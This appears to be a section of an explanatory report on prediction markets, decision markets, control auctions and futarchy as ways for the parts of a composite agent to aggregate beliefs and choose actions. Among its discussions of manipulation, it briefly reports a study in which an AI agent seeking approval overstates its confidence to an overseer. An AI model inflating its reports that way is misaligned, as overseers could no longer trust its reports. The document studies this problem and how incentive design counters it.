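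Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* gives the two best-known proper rules. The quadratic rule pays 1 minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster with belief $b$ expects $b\ln r + (1-b)\ln(1-r)$ from reporting $r$. Its slope in $r$ is $\frac{b}{r} - \frac{1-b}{1-r}$, which is zero only when $r = b$.

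Robin Hanson turned scoring rules into a market with one current forecast, which any trader may change. Once the answer is known, the trader receives the score of its new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The trader cannot affect the old score, so it still does best to enter its true belief. In total, the sponsor pays the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. With the logarithmic rule and a first forecast of 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however many traders take part.

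The same rule can take the form of an automated market maker, a program that always offers to sell contracts at a price that depends on how many it has already sold. If it has sold $q_{yes}$ and $q_{no}$ contracts, a further purchase costs whatever it adds to

$C = \beta \ln\left(e^{q_{yes}/\beta} + e^{q_{no}/\beta}\right)$

where $\beta$ determines how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose $\beta$ is 100, nobody has traded yet, and the price is 0.5. The table shows what a trader who is 70% sure of yes can expect, depending on the price at which it stops buying.

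| Price at which it stops | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if yes | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 5.4 |

This trader moves the price a long way by itself, but it still does best to stop when the price matches its true belief, at least if it trades only once. A market maker also suits small groups because traders don't have to wait for someone who wants the opposite bet.

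### Markets that match weighted votes

Airiau and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, some markets lead to the same decision as a weighted vote. Their proof uses the same assumptions as the facts example, so a subagent with accuracy $q$ assigns probability $q$ to the answer its signal favours. Each subagent starts with 1 unit of money and takes the price as given. The group chooses yes if the price of yes is above 0.5.

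Suppose the strongest of the five subagents and one of the three weakest have seen signals for yes, and the other three have seen signals for no. The table shows what each stakes in two kinds of market.

| Accuracy | Belief in yes | Stake if it maximises expected money | Stake with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 on yes | 0.79 on yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 on no | 0.42 on no |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 on no | 0.23 on no |
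| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 on no | 0.23 on no |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 on yes | 0.17 on yes |
| **Price of yes** | | **0.40** | **0.52** |

Traders that maximise expected money stake all of it on whichever contract they think is underpriced. With 2 units on yes and 3 on no, the price of yes is 0.40 and the group chooses no, as it would by simple majority. The market and a majority vote always agree, because the price of yes is above 0.5 only if more than half of the money is on yes, and traders bet on yes only if the probability they assign to it is at least as high as the price.

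Staking everything is reckless if more questions will follow, because one wrong bet would bankrupt the trader. A trader with logarithmic utility values money by its logarithm, so losing everything is infinitely bad. If its belief $b$ is above the price $p$, it stakes a fraction $\frac{b-p}{1-p}$ of its money on yes. This is called Kelly betting, and it makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. When all traders start with the same amount and bet this way, the price is the mean of their beliefs. Here the mean is 2.6/5 = 0.52, so the group chooses yes.

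Each belief differs from 0.5 by $q - 0.5$, so the mean is above 0.5 exactly when yes wins a vote with weights proportional to $2q-1$. In the example, the weights are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and yes wins by 1.0 to 0.8. These weights are close to the optimal ones, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, but give very accurate subagents slightly too little influence. If the most accurate subagent favours yes and the other four favour no, the mean belief is 0.48 and the group chooses no, although yes is still a little more likely. Such cases are rare, and over all possible signals the market with logarithmic utility is right with probability 0.898, compared with 0.9 for the best weighted vote and 0.82 for simple majority.

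Airiau and colleagues close the remaining gap with a tax on winnings. When the price is 0.5, a trader that wins $x$ keeps

$\frac{1-e^{-kx}}{k}$

where $k$ sets the severity of the tax. The trader keeps almost all of a very small win but never more than $1/k$. As $k$ grows, all stakes shrink, but at a price of 0.5 they become proportional to the optimal weights. If the optimal vote favours yes, more money is then on yes at that price, which pushes the price above 0.5. The drawback is that traders with almost nothing at stake have little reason to think carefully or look for evidence.

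The traders' attitude to risk can have the same effect without a tax. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) show in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* that traders with exponential utility, whose bets do not depend on their wealth, bring the price to the geometric mean of their beliefs. This amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, and the optimal vote adds up the same logarithms. If the five subagents are equally cautious, the price of yes is about 0.55.

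An observer who saw all five signals would, by Bayes' rule, give yes a probability of 72%. These prices are all too close to 0.5 because each trader bets on its own signal and ignores what the others' bets reveal. A composite agent can therefore use the prices to choose the likelier answer, but should not rely on them when its decision depends on how likely that answer is.

In all these markets, only the subagent itself has to know how accurate it is. The strongest subagent stakes more than the others because it expects to profit. Exaggerating its confidence would also risk large losses. At a price of 0.5, a trader with logarithmic utility who is 70% sure should stake 40% of its money. If it bets as though it were 99% sure, it stakes 98% and has a 30% chance of losing that stake.

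### Wealth as a track record

When the same subagents trade on one question after another, their money also records how well they have done. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, follow traders with logarithmic utility through a long series of questions. Let trader $i$ have a share $w_i$ of all the money and belief $p_i$. The price is the average belief weighted by wealth, $p = \sum_i w_ip_i$. Once the answer is known, each trader's share becomes

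$w_i\frac{p_i}{p}$ if the answer is yes, and $w_i\frac{1-p_i}{1-p}$ if it is no.

This is Bayes' rule, with each trader's share of the money as the probability that it is the trader to believe. In the example above, all five subagents start with 20% of the money and the price is 0.52. If yes is right, the strongest subagent's share rises to 35%, while the second strongest, which was unlucky this time, falls to 12%. Luck soon matters less as the subagents answer more questions. After ten questions on which they are right 9, 7, 6, 6 and 6 times, the strongest has 87% of the money.

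Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the answers arise. They measure a forecaster's loss by adding up $\ln(1/\text{probability})$ over all questions, using the probability it gave to the right answer each time. If the market's total loss is $L$ and trader $i$'s is $L_i$, then trader $i$ ends up with a share of $w_ie^{L-L_i}$. No share can exceed 1, so

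$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}$

If five subagents start with equal money, the market's total log loss can therefore exceed that of the best subagent by at most $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, however many questions they trade on.

In one simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, a hundred traders with fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two thirds. The price had followed the evidence, although no trader had changed its belief. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe this as learning by the market's "composite agent".

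But the guarantee compares the market only with its best single trader, and many weak signals combined can be much more accurate than that trader. Suppose the 101 voters from the section on delegation, 100 with accuracy 0.6 and one with accuracy 0.7, keep betting only on their own signals. The most accurate voter eventually owns nearly all the money, so the group ends up right 70% of the time instead of about 98%, the same as if everyone had delegated to that voter.

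Traders can slow this down by treating the price as evidence and betting as if their belief lay somewhere between their own opinion and the price. In the simulations, this kept wealth more evenly spread, but the price swung more with recent results. If all the traders are rational and know that the others are too, each should go further and adopt the price as their own belief, since it reflects at least as much information as any one of them has. Nobody would then have a reason to trade unless a sponsor paid for better forecasts.

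### Garrabrant induction

Some facts, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, are uncertain only because nobody has finished working them out. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of doubt, because it requires anything that follows from basic truths of arithmetic, such as 1 + 1 = 2, to be as certain as they are. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such doubts as prices in a market, a method known as logical induction or Garrabrant induction.

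Each sentence in a formal language has a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The traders are computer programs, and they include every trading strategy that can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues define the prices as a good set of beliefs if no trader can exploit the market.

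"Logical Induction" proves that an algorithm can find such prices. The algorithm simulates a growing number of traders with limited budgets. Each day it looks for prices at which their combined trades could gain almost nothing, whichever unproved sentences turn out to be true.

One can derive most of the method's other properties by imagining a trader that would profit if they failed. If the price of a sentence swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must settle. If the market kept underpricing a recognisable series of theorems, a trader could buy each one and wait for its proof, so the market must come to price such theorems highly before they are proved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified many of Srinivasa Ramanujan's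 conjectures and learned to trust the later ones before he could prove them. When there is no pattern to find, prices settle at the observed frequency. For example, if nobody can predict distant digits of π quickly, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

The market can price sentences about its own prices. For example, a sentence might be true only if its own price tomorrow is below 0.8. If traders were sure it was true, they would push the price up and make it false, and if they were sure it was false, they would push the price down and make it true. Over a series of such sentences, the prices approach 0.8.

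Garrabrant induction shows that a reasoner's beliefs can come entirely from competition among parts that are each much simpler than the whole. But these parts trade only for profit and have no preferences about what the reasoner does, unlike the subagents of a composite agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it makes no decisions.

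### Withheld information and manipulation

A market can also fail to reveal what its traders know. In an example from Conitzer, two traders each see the result of a different fair coin toss and bet on whether the results match. Together they know the answer, but each alone still thinks a match is 50% likely, so neither has a reason to trade and the price stays at 0.5.

If the second coin is slightly biased towards heads, the first trader buys a little after seeing heads and sells a little after seeing tails. This reveals its result, so the second trader can work out the answer. But the first trader can do better by making the opposite bet. The second trader then draws the wrong conclusion and pushes the price all the way to the wrong end, where the first trader can buy, for almost nothing, contracts that are certain to pay 1.

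This trick works because each result is useless without the other. The danger is smaller when signals are independent given the true answer, as in the facts example. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) cites earlier work showing that under a market scoring rule, traders with such signals do best to reveal them at once, before other traders make them less valuable. Conitzer's remedy is to have traders report their evidence directly and to pay each trader for how much their evidence improves the forecast. He thinks this is probably impractical, because the group would need a list of everything a trader might know.

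Some traders may care more about the price than about their profits. The usual reply is that manipulation attracts other traders, who make money by correcting it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this in 817 markets on Manifold, an online platform where traders could donate their winnings to charity. In each market, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 or do nothing. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets with a currency redeemable for dollars had similar results. One explanation is that traders learn from prices and mistake some of the manipulation for information.

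Markets with more traders, and markets where traders could check the price against another platform, were harder to manipulate. A composite agent with a handful of subagents has neither advantage. In simulations from *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), a rich trader with a biased view shifted the price in proportion to its share of the money, and the shift lasted longer when others followed the crowd or learned slowly. If traders have logarithmic utility, a subagent with 40% of the money that believes yes is 60% likely, but bets as though it were 10% likely, lowers the price by 0.2. It should expect to lose money, and therefore influence over later questions, but it may think the present question is worth the loss.

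### Questions that never resolve

Prediction markets depend on someone eventually announcing the right answer, and whoever does so has power over the traders' money. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that traders can profit directly from a wrong announcement. They propose that people vote on the result with their own money at stake, followed by a review in selected cases, and prove that this makes manipulation unprofitable. However, many questions have no answer that anyone could announce, which *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes as a severe limit on prediction markets for scientific problems.

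Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that resolves itself. Traders report forecasts in turn, and each can see all the earlier reports. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the truth. If a trader changed the forecast from $q$ to $q'$ and the last forecast is $r$, the trader receives

$r\ln\frac{q'}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q}$

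For example, a trader that raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if the last forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.09 if it is 0.5.

The last trader has seen all the earlier reports as well as its own signal, so it is better informed than anyone before it. An honest trader's belief is its best guess at what a better-informed trader will believe. A trader might still exaggerate to push the last forecast towards certainty, but this has little effect if enough independent signals arrive between its forecast and the last one. Too few signals arrive after the final few traders report, so those traders get a flat fee. The market ends at random, so nobody knows in advance whose forecast will settle the bets.

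Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium. There are others, including one in which all traders repeat the same forecast and earn nothing. The proof assumes that traders are rational and indifferent to risk, that their signals are independent, and that they share a common prior. This means that before seeing any signals, all traders give the same probabilities to every combination of answer and signals, and everyone knows this.

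Parts of one agent may well lack a common prior. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, consider two groups of traders, each with its own prior. If the last trader comes from the first group, everyone's pay depends on the first group's view. A trader in the second group who thinks yes is 20% likely, but expects the last forecast to be 80%, earns most by reporting 80%. Brown and McCormick conclude that the market does not in general reward honesty when priors differ, but leave open how different the priors can be before it stops doing so.

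*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical of markets that pay out at their own final price, calling them bubbles with no fundamental value. One such market, on whether scientific findings would replicate, correctly predicted 75% of the results. But its organisers settled it at the final prices only because the replications took too long, and the traders had expected it to settle on the real results. The paper does not count Srinivasan and colleagues' design as a true market, since each trader's pay depends on a later trader's report. Srinivasan and colleagues listed experiments as the most important next step.

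*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that pays traders for evidence as well as forecasts. If no outside answer arrives, the evidence they have submitted settles the bets. The paper proves that a trader can gain only a little by misreporting its beliefs or evidence, whatever the others do. Its main example is a market on which AI language model is best for a given task, where traders could submit test results.

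Disputes about values are even harder because there may be no truth for evidence to reveal. Brown and McCormick give the example of whether school should start at 9 am. In the values example, a contract on "P is the best option" would never pay out. Suppose A, B and C instead used a self-resolving market in which each subagent's chance of being the last trader equaled its weight. A would report 1 if it came last, and B and C would report 0, so the best forecast for any earlier trader would be 0.40. The subagents would learn only A's weight from the price, which they already knew. Brown and McCormick suspect that if traders had very different priors, such a market might amount to voting with tokens.

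A market can still help with the factual part of a mixed dispute. Kira's delegates could bet on whether biologists will find pain receptors in clams by a certain date, and then bargain over whether that matters. But if what she eats for dinner depends on the market price, some delegates will want to distort it, as they would a vote. Any market whose prices determine the action has this problem.

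## Markets and auctions that choose the action

A decision market runs a separate prediction market for each action a group could take, and the group takes the action with the best forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) gives the example of a company choosing between marketing campaigns. Traders bet on how much the company will sell under each campaign, and the company runs the one with the highest forecast. In the simplest version, bets on the other campaigns are void and traders get their money back, because nobody will learn how those campaigns would have gone.

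Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and later gave the name futarchy to a government that runs on them. Citizens would vote on a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. The subagents of a composite agent could likewise vote on goals and bet on how to reach them, but the vote on goals would have the usual problems of voting. In the values example, the subagents agree on the facts, so futarchy would be only a vote.

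### Why following the best price rewards lying

Suppose actions X and Y can each succeed or fail, and the group will take whichever has the higher price when the markets close. Traders earn money for improving the forecasts, under the quadratic scoring rule. X is correctly priced at 0.70. Y is priced at 0.30, but the last trader knows that it would succeed with probability 0.60. Correcting the price of Y would earn the trader (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.09 on average, but only if the group takes Y.

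| | Honest trading | Talking X down |
|---|---|---|
| Final price of X | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Final price of Y | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Action taken | X | Y |
| Trader's expected pay | 0 | 0.09 |
| Group's chance of success | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The false report about X costs the trader nothing, because the market on X is void once the group takes Y. The group pays for advice that makes its decision worse.

Bad news about the favourite can go unrewarded too. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, the market on solar is void and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also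 falsely claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company invests in solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under the paper's scoring rule.

A trader does profit from honesty when it knows that an underpriced action is best. If the true chance for Y had been 0.80, correcting its price would have led the group to take Y and earned the trader 0.25. The problem arises when a trader's knowledge is about an action the group should reject.

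Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can ensure honesty if the group always takes the action with the best price. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that honest reporting can be best for every trader only if the group always has some chance of taking each action. If two traders' beliefs differ only about an action the group will certainly not take, any given report earns them both the same on average. The same report is therefore best for both, but it cannot match both traders' beliefs.

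### Giving every action a chance

The solution is to choose the action at random and divide each trader's score by the probability of choosing that action. The favourite can have almost all of the probability, as long as every other action has some. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and divides the mark by the probability of picking it, students can expect the same total as if the assistant had marked everything, so they have no reason to neglect the questions that the assistant rarely picks.

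In the example, suppose the group takes the higher-priced action with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. Giving a falsely low forecast for X now risks a penalty, because the group might still take X and score that forecast.

| | Honest trading | Talking X down to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking Y | 5% | 95% |
| Expected pay from the market on Y | 0.05 × 0.09/0.05 = 0.09 | 0.95 × 0.09/0.95 = 0.09 |
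| Expected pay from the market on X | 0 | −0.05 × 0.0225/0.05 = −0.0225 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.0675 |

The chance of each action cancels out of a trader's expected pay, so the trader expects the same pay as if the group could test every action. A trader that cares only about its expected pay from the current trade therefore does best by being honest. One that also cares about later trades may still gain by misleading other traders and correcting them later, as in any prediction market.

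The drawback is that the group sometimes takes an action it knows to be worse. It can do this less often, but the payments then have to be larger. The table shows what an honest trader gains or loses if the group happens to take Y.

| Chance of taking Y | Group's chance of success | Trader's gain if Y succeeds | Trader's loss if Y fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.695 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 0.699 | 33 | 27 |
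| 0.1% | 0.6999 | 330 | 270 |

The trader's expected pay is 0.09 in every row, but a subagent that cannot afford to lose 270 may prefer not to reveal what it knows. The group loses little by sometimes taking Y in this example, because Y is nearly as good as X. If Y were certain to be a disaster, even a 0.1% chance of taking it might be too high.

Wang and Pfeiffer show how traders can avoid such debts. Traders buy contracts that pay out only if the group takes an action and it succeeds, and the payout is 1 divided by the chance that the group takes that action. If the group has a 5% chance of taking Y, a contract on Y pays 20 with probability 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. It is therefore worth 0.60 to the informed trader, the same as an ordinary contract if the group were certain to take Y. The trader can lose only what it paid, but it loses that money 97% of the time, because it gets no refund if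 the group takes X or if Y fails. It doesn't need to know the chance of Y in advance, because a smaller chance means a proportionally larger payout.

Commenters on the idea have suggested a way to tie up less money. A group with a thousand questions could open a market on each and announce that only one market, drawn at random, will count. Traders could then use the same money in all thousand.

The group also has to carry out the randomly chosen action when it is a bad one. By then every subagent may agree that Y is worse than X, and they will all be tempted to take X instead. But if traders expect the group to switch, they lose their reason to be honest about unpopular actions.

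### Paying for a recommendation

A group that only wants to know what to do can avoid random choices by asking one expert to recommend an action and paying the expert according to the outcome. If the expert also reports the action's chance of success, the quadratic rule alone is a poor way to set the payment, because it rewards predictability. An expert who recommends X and reports 0.70 expects a score of 0.79, but one who recommends an action that is certain to fail and reports 0 gets 1.

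A bonus of 1 for success solves this. If the expert recommends an action with a chance of success $p$ and reports $p$ honestly, its expected pay is

$1 - p(1-p) + p = 1 + p^2$

This comes to 1.49 for X, 1.36 for Y and 1 for the certain failure, so the expert does best by recommending X. The bonus does not depend on the number reported, so the expert still does best by reporting that number honestly. Chen and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist for a broad class of decision-makers, including any that maximise expected value.

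The group learns less when it bases its decision on the expert's report. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that the group can then get an honest answer only about the expected utility of the recommended action. It cannot score forecasts for actions it did not take. It also cannot reward a full forecast of the recommended action's possible results, because the expert would earn more from actions with predictable results and might pass over a better one.

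The method also works best with a single expert. Suppose several subagents made recommendations in turn, and the group wanted to reward each one for improving on the previous recommendation. If one subagent recommended action X and the next recommended action Y, the group could not measure how much better Y was, because it would take only one of the two actions.

### Auctions for control

In an auction for control, each subagent proposes an action and bids for the right to carry it out. The highest bidder pays its bid, takes its action and receives the reward that follows. Ngo prefers auctions to prediction markets for choosing actions because a subagent that wants a complex plan to succeed needs control over all the plan's parts at once, whereas a trader can profit from predicting any one part.

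Suppose success earns a reward of 1. A subagent that proposes X expects 0.70, and one that proposes Y expects 0.60. If both bid what they expect, X wins. If the second subagent bids 0.75 to win, it pays 0.75 and receives 0.60 on average, so it loses an average of 0.15 per win. If it starts with 3 units of money, it will run out after about 20 wins.

A subagent can gain, though, by bidding less than the reward it expects. The subagent that proposes X could bid 0.65, still win, and keep 0.05 on average. If it misjudges its rival and bids 0.58, Y wins. Charging the winner only the second-highest bid removes the reason to underbid, provided that a subagent's estimate of its own reward does not depend on what the others know.

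Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Conitzer based their theory of rational choice, bounded inductive rationality, on such auctions. The bidders are hypotheses, simple programs that each recommend an action and promise a reward. Like the traders in Garrabrant induction, they can represent any pattern that a program could find in reasonable time, but here they also choose what the agent does. A hypothesis keeps its money if the agent gets the promised reward. If it promises too much, it runs out of money, but it receives a little more from time to time so that the agent tests it again in case its losses were due to chance. The new money is scarce enough that, in the long run, the agent's average reward does not fall short of the winning promises.

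The auction makes no payments for actions that the group did not take, so it needs no void bets. But it gives subagents little reason to expose one another's mistakes. A subagent that knows an action will fail can only wait for the rival backing it to lose money, and the group suffers the failures in the meantime. The subagents must also agree on what counts as a reward, which again requires a vote on goals.

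### Subagents with a stake in the decision

These designs assume that traders and bidders care only about money, but a subagent usually cares which action the group takes. If the group always takes the action with the best price, a subagent that prefers Y can bet X's price down for free. The market for X is void once the group chooses Y, and *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that bets in a void market have no financial consequences.

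If every action has some chance of being taken, such manipulation has an expected cost, but a small one. In the example with a 5% chance for the lower-priced action, a subagent can push the price of X just below 0.60 at an expected cost of (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01. This raises the chance of Y from 5% to 95%, so it benefits any subagent that values having Y instead of X at more than about 0.011. To deter a subagent that values it at 1, the group would have to multiply all payments by 90. An honest trader who corrected the price of Y would then win 594 or lose 486 in the rare case that the group took Y.

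Manipulation is even cheaper if the group makes some decisions at random without increasing the payments to match. One critic of futarchy imagines a government that awards a contract at random 1% of the time and settles the bets only then. In the other 99% of cases, it voids the bets and follows the higher price 80% of the time. A company that props up its own price wins the contract about 79% of the time and loses its stake only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to risk 158 times the contract's value. Dividing payments by the chance that the bets are settled removes this advantage, but honest traders then need far more money to bet against the company.

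*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes compensating experts for decisions they dislike. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if she rents it. Suppose she rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and the forecaster's gain is worth 0.1. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses only 0.04 by reporting 50%, so lying is profitable. If the mayor adds 0.1 to the forecaster's pay whenever she chooses the park, the forecaster no longer cares which place she picks and does best by reporting honestly.

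This requires the mayor to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If she knows only that the gain is between 0.05 and 0.15, and pays 0.1, the forecaster may still gain up to 0.05 by changing her decision. It will lie only when its true estimate is within √0.05, or about 22 percentage points, of her threshold. Multiplying the quadratic score by ten narrows that range to about 7 points. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind and finds that the penalty for lying needs to be especially large only near the threshold, where a lie can change the decision. Subagents bargaining over compensation would have another reason to lie, because each could claim more by exaggerating its losses.

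Lovén and colleagues study the same conflict in an AI agent that must report its confidence before acting and is more likely to get approval if it reports a high number. The agent is scored on accuracy but also values approval. If the chance of approval equals the reported confidence and approval is worth 0.2 to the agent, it does best under the quadratic rule by overstating its confidence by 0.10. An overseer who only wants good decisions does better by approving only reports above a sharp threshold, but this gives agents whose true confidence is just below the threshold a reason to exaggerate.

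Some subagents may also influence how the group later judges whether an action succeeded, for example because they carry it out themselves. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a condition under which paid advice is still honest:

$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon$

Here $\gamma$ is what an adviser would expect to lose by lying if it had no influence over the judgement, and $D$ is its stake in the decision. The adviser's report can change the probability of any verdict by at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ measures how much its pay depends on the verdict. Doubling all payments doubles $\gamma$ and $L$ but not $D$, so large enough payments can outweigh any limited stake in the decision. But if $2L\varepsilon$ is greater than $\gamma$, no increase in pay will help.

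Whoever writes the proposals can exploit a market too. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers organisations that adopt a proposal if traders expect it to raise the price of the organisation's digital token. A proposer can raise the token's price in the market that assumes the proposal passes, without creating matching value for token holders. The suggested defences need human reviewers, so such an organisation could not both accept proposals from anyone and adopt them automatically.

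An auction at least makes a subagent pay for the action it wants. The subagent that overbid for Y lost 0.15 each time. That loss may be worth it to the subagent if it wants Y for its own sake, but the group still gets the action with the lower reward.

### Prices and causes

Even accurate prices can mislead a group about what its actions would cause. The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025) that decision markets estimate what will happen if the group takes an action, and that this estimate includes the effect of anything the action would reveal. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better if its board fired Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the board's chair wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would seem more likely to be true, and she might go on to damage the company. Traders could then expect a lower share price if she fires him,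 even though firing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same general objection in 2015.

If the market decides instead of the chair, her motives no longer matter, but Dynomight argues that the problem remains. In one example, a group will flip whichever of two coins has the higher contract price. A contract pays 1 if its coin lands heads and is refunded if its coin isn't flipped. One coin is ordinary and lands heads 60% of the time. The other is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads, so the ordinary coin is the better choice. But if traders will learn the truth about the trick coin before the market closes, a contract on it will either pay 1 or be refunded, so it is worth buying at almost any price below 1.

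*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how the argument moved to the betting site Manifold, where Bolton Bailey turned the two coins into a real market. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid the trick coin far above the ordinary one while they didn't know its nature. But the final prices were sound, because traders learned its nature a day before the market closed.

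Dynomight then changed the rules so that the error could last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that someone reveals the nature of the trick coin. Either event is equally likely to come first. If the market closes first, the group flips the trick coin, and a contract on it is worth 0.59. If the truth comes out first, the contract pays 1 with probability 0.59, and otherwise the trader gets back the price $p$. The fair price is therefore

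$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 + 0.41p), \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.74$

This is above the ordinary coin's 0.60, so if the market closes before anyone learns the truth, the group flips the worse coin.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that both cases produce badly biased prices but replied that groups can avoid them. The bias arises when a group decides using information that arrived after traders set the prices. Hanson calls this decision selection bias and had listed it in the early slides *Conditional Markets*. He recommends letting people with inside information trade, and announcing each decision shortly before making it. If the group does not know when it will have to decide, it can open a market before each time it might decide, with three options: flip the ordinary coin, flip the trick coin or wait.

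In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that prices are a poor guide to an action's effects only when the decision uses information missing from the prices, so the market should decide directly. He also suggests random decisions as a check. In a passage that the commenter vin quoted to Dynomight, he proposes that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, because dropping a good policy usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. This improves estimates of outcomes without a policy but can leave estimates of outcomes with it biased.

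Dynomight had also proved that no payout rule can make traders bid their true beliefs if a low final price always cancels the bets. The proof resembles the one by Chen and colleagues. Two traders may agree about every case in which the bets count and disagree about the rest, and any payout rule gives them the same incentives. The theorem does not cover groups that sometimes take low-priced actions at random, and Dynomight accepts that the flaw can be fixed, though any fix has drawbacks.

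A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the bias mostly inflates the prices of options that are unlikely to win. In a market on cancer treatments, for example, one option might be to amputate the patient's left leg, which is the best treatment only if a scan shows something rare. Traders can safely buy contracts on amputation before the scan, because they will get their money back unless the scan supports it. But if the group looked likely to amputate without waiting for the scan, traders would sell. This reasoning holds when traders can tell whether more information will come before the decision. In Dynomight's second coin case they can't tell, and the wrong option can win.

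The critic who gave the contract example also argued that a market in full control can create the bias by itself. Suppose somebody proposes building a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would lower national welfare by 0.02. Without the bull, welfare will be 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, which are equally likely, and some traders know which is coming. If traders come to believe that markets approve such monuments 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad times, they will expect welfare of 0.88 after approval and 0.60 after rejection, so the market will approve the bull. A small trader who knows that the bull is a waste cannot profit by betting on welfare after rejection, because that bet is void once the bull is approved.

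A trader large enough to change the decision can profit, however. If welfare would be 0.88 with the bull and 0.90 without it, the trader can buy contracts on rejection at prices from 0.60 to just under 0.90. These purchases make the group reject the bull, and the contracts are then worth more than the trader paid. Such a belief could therefore survive more easily among thousands of small traders than among a few large subagents, unless one of the subagents wants the bull.

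Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should ignore what its own choice reveals. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken the action. The theories differ in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a thousand dollars from an open one. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the thousand. Contracts on leaving the thousand would trade near a million, so an agent that followed a decision market would leave it, as evidential decision theory recommends. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision theory in general. Hanson took no side and told Dynomight only that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of estimate. Under both theories,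 the agent would reject the bull if it already knew what its traders knew, because approving the bull would then reveal nothing about the times ahead.

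## The procedures compared on the same decisions

When subagents disagree about facts, the group can compare the procedures directly by counting how often each one gives the right answer. In the facts example, the five subagents are right with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and their errors are independent. We assume for now that all five want the group to be right.

### The facts example, procedure by procedure

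If a lottery gives each subagent an equal chance of deciding, its probability of being right is the average of theirs, (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.68.

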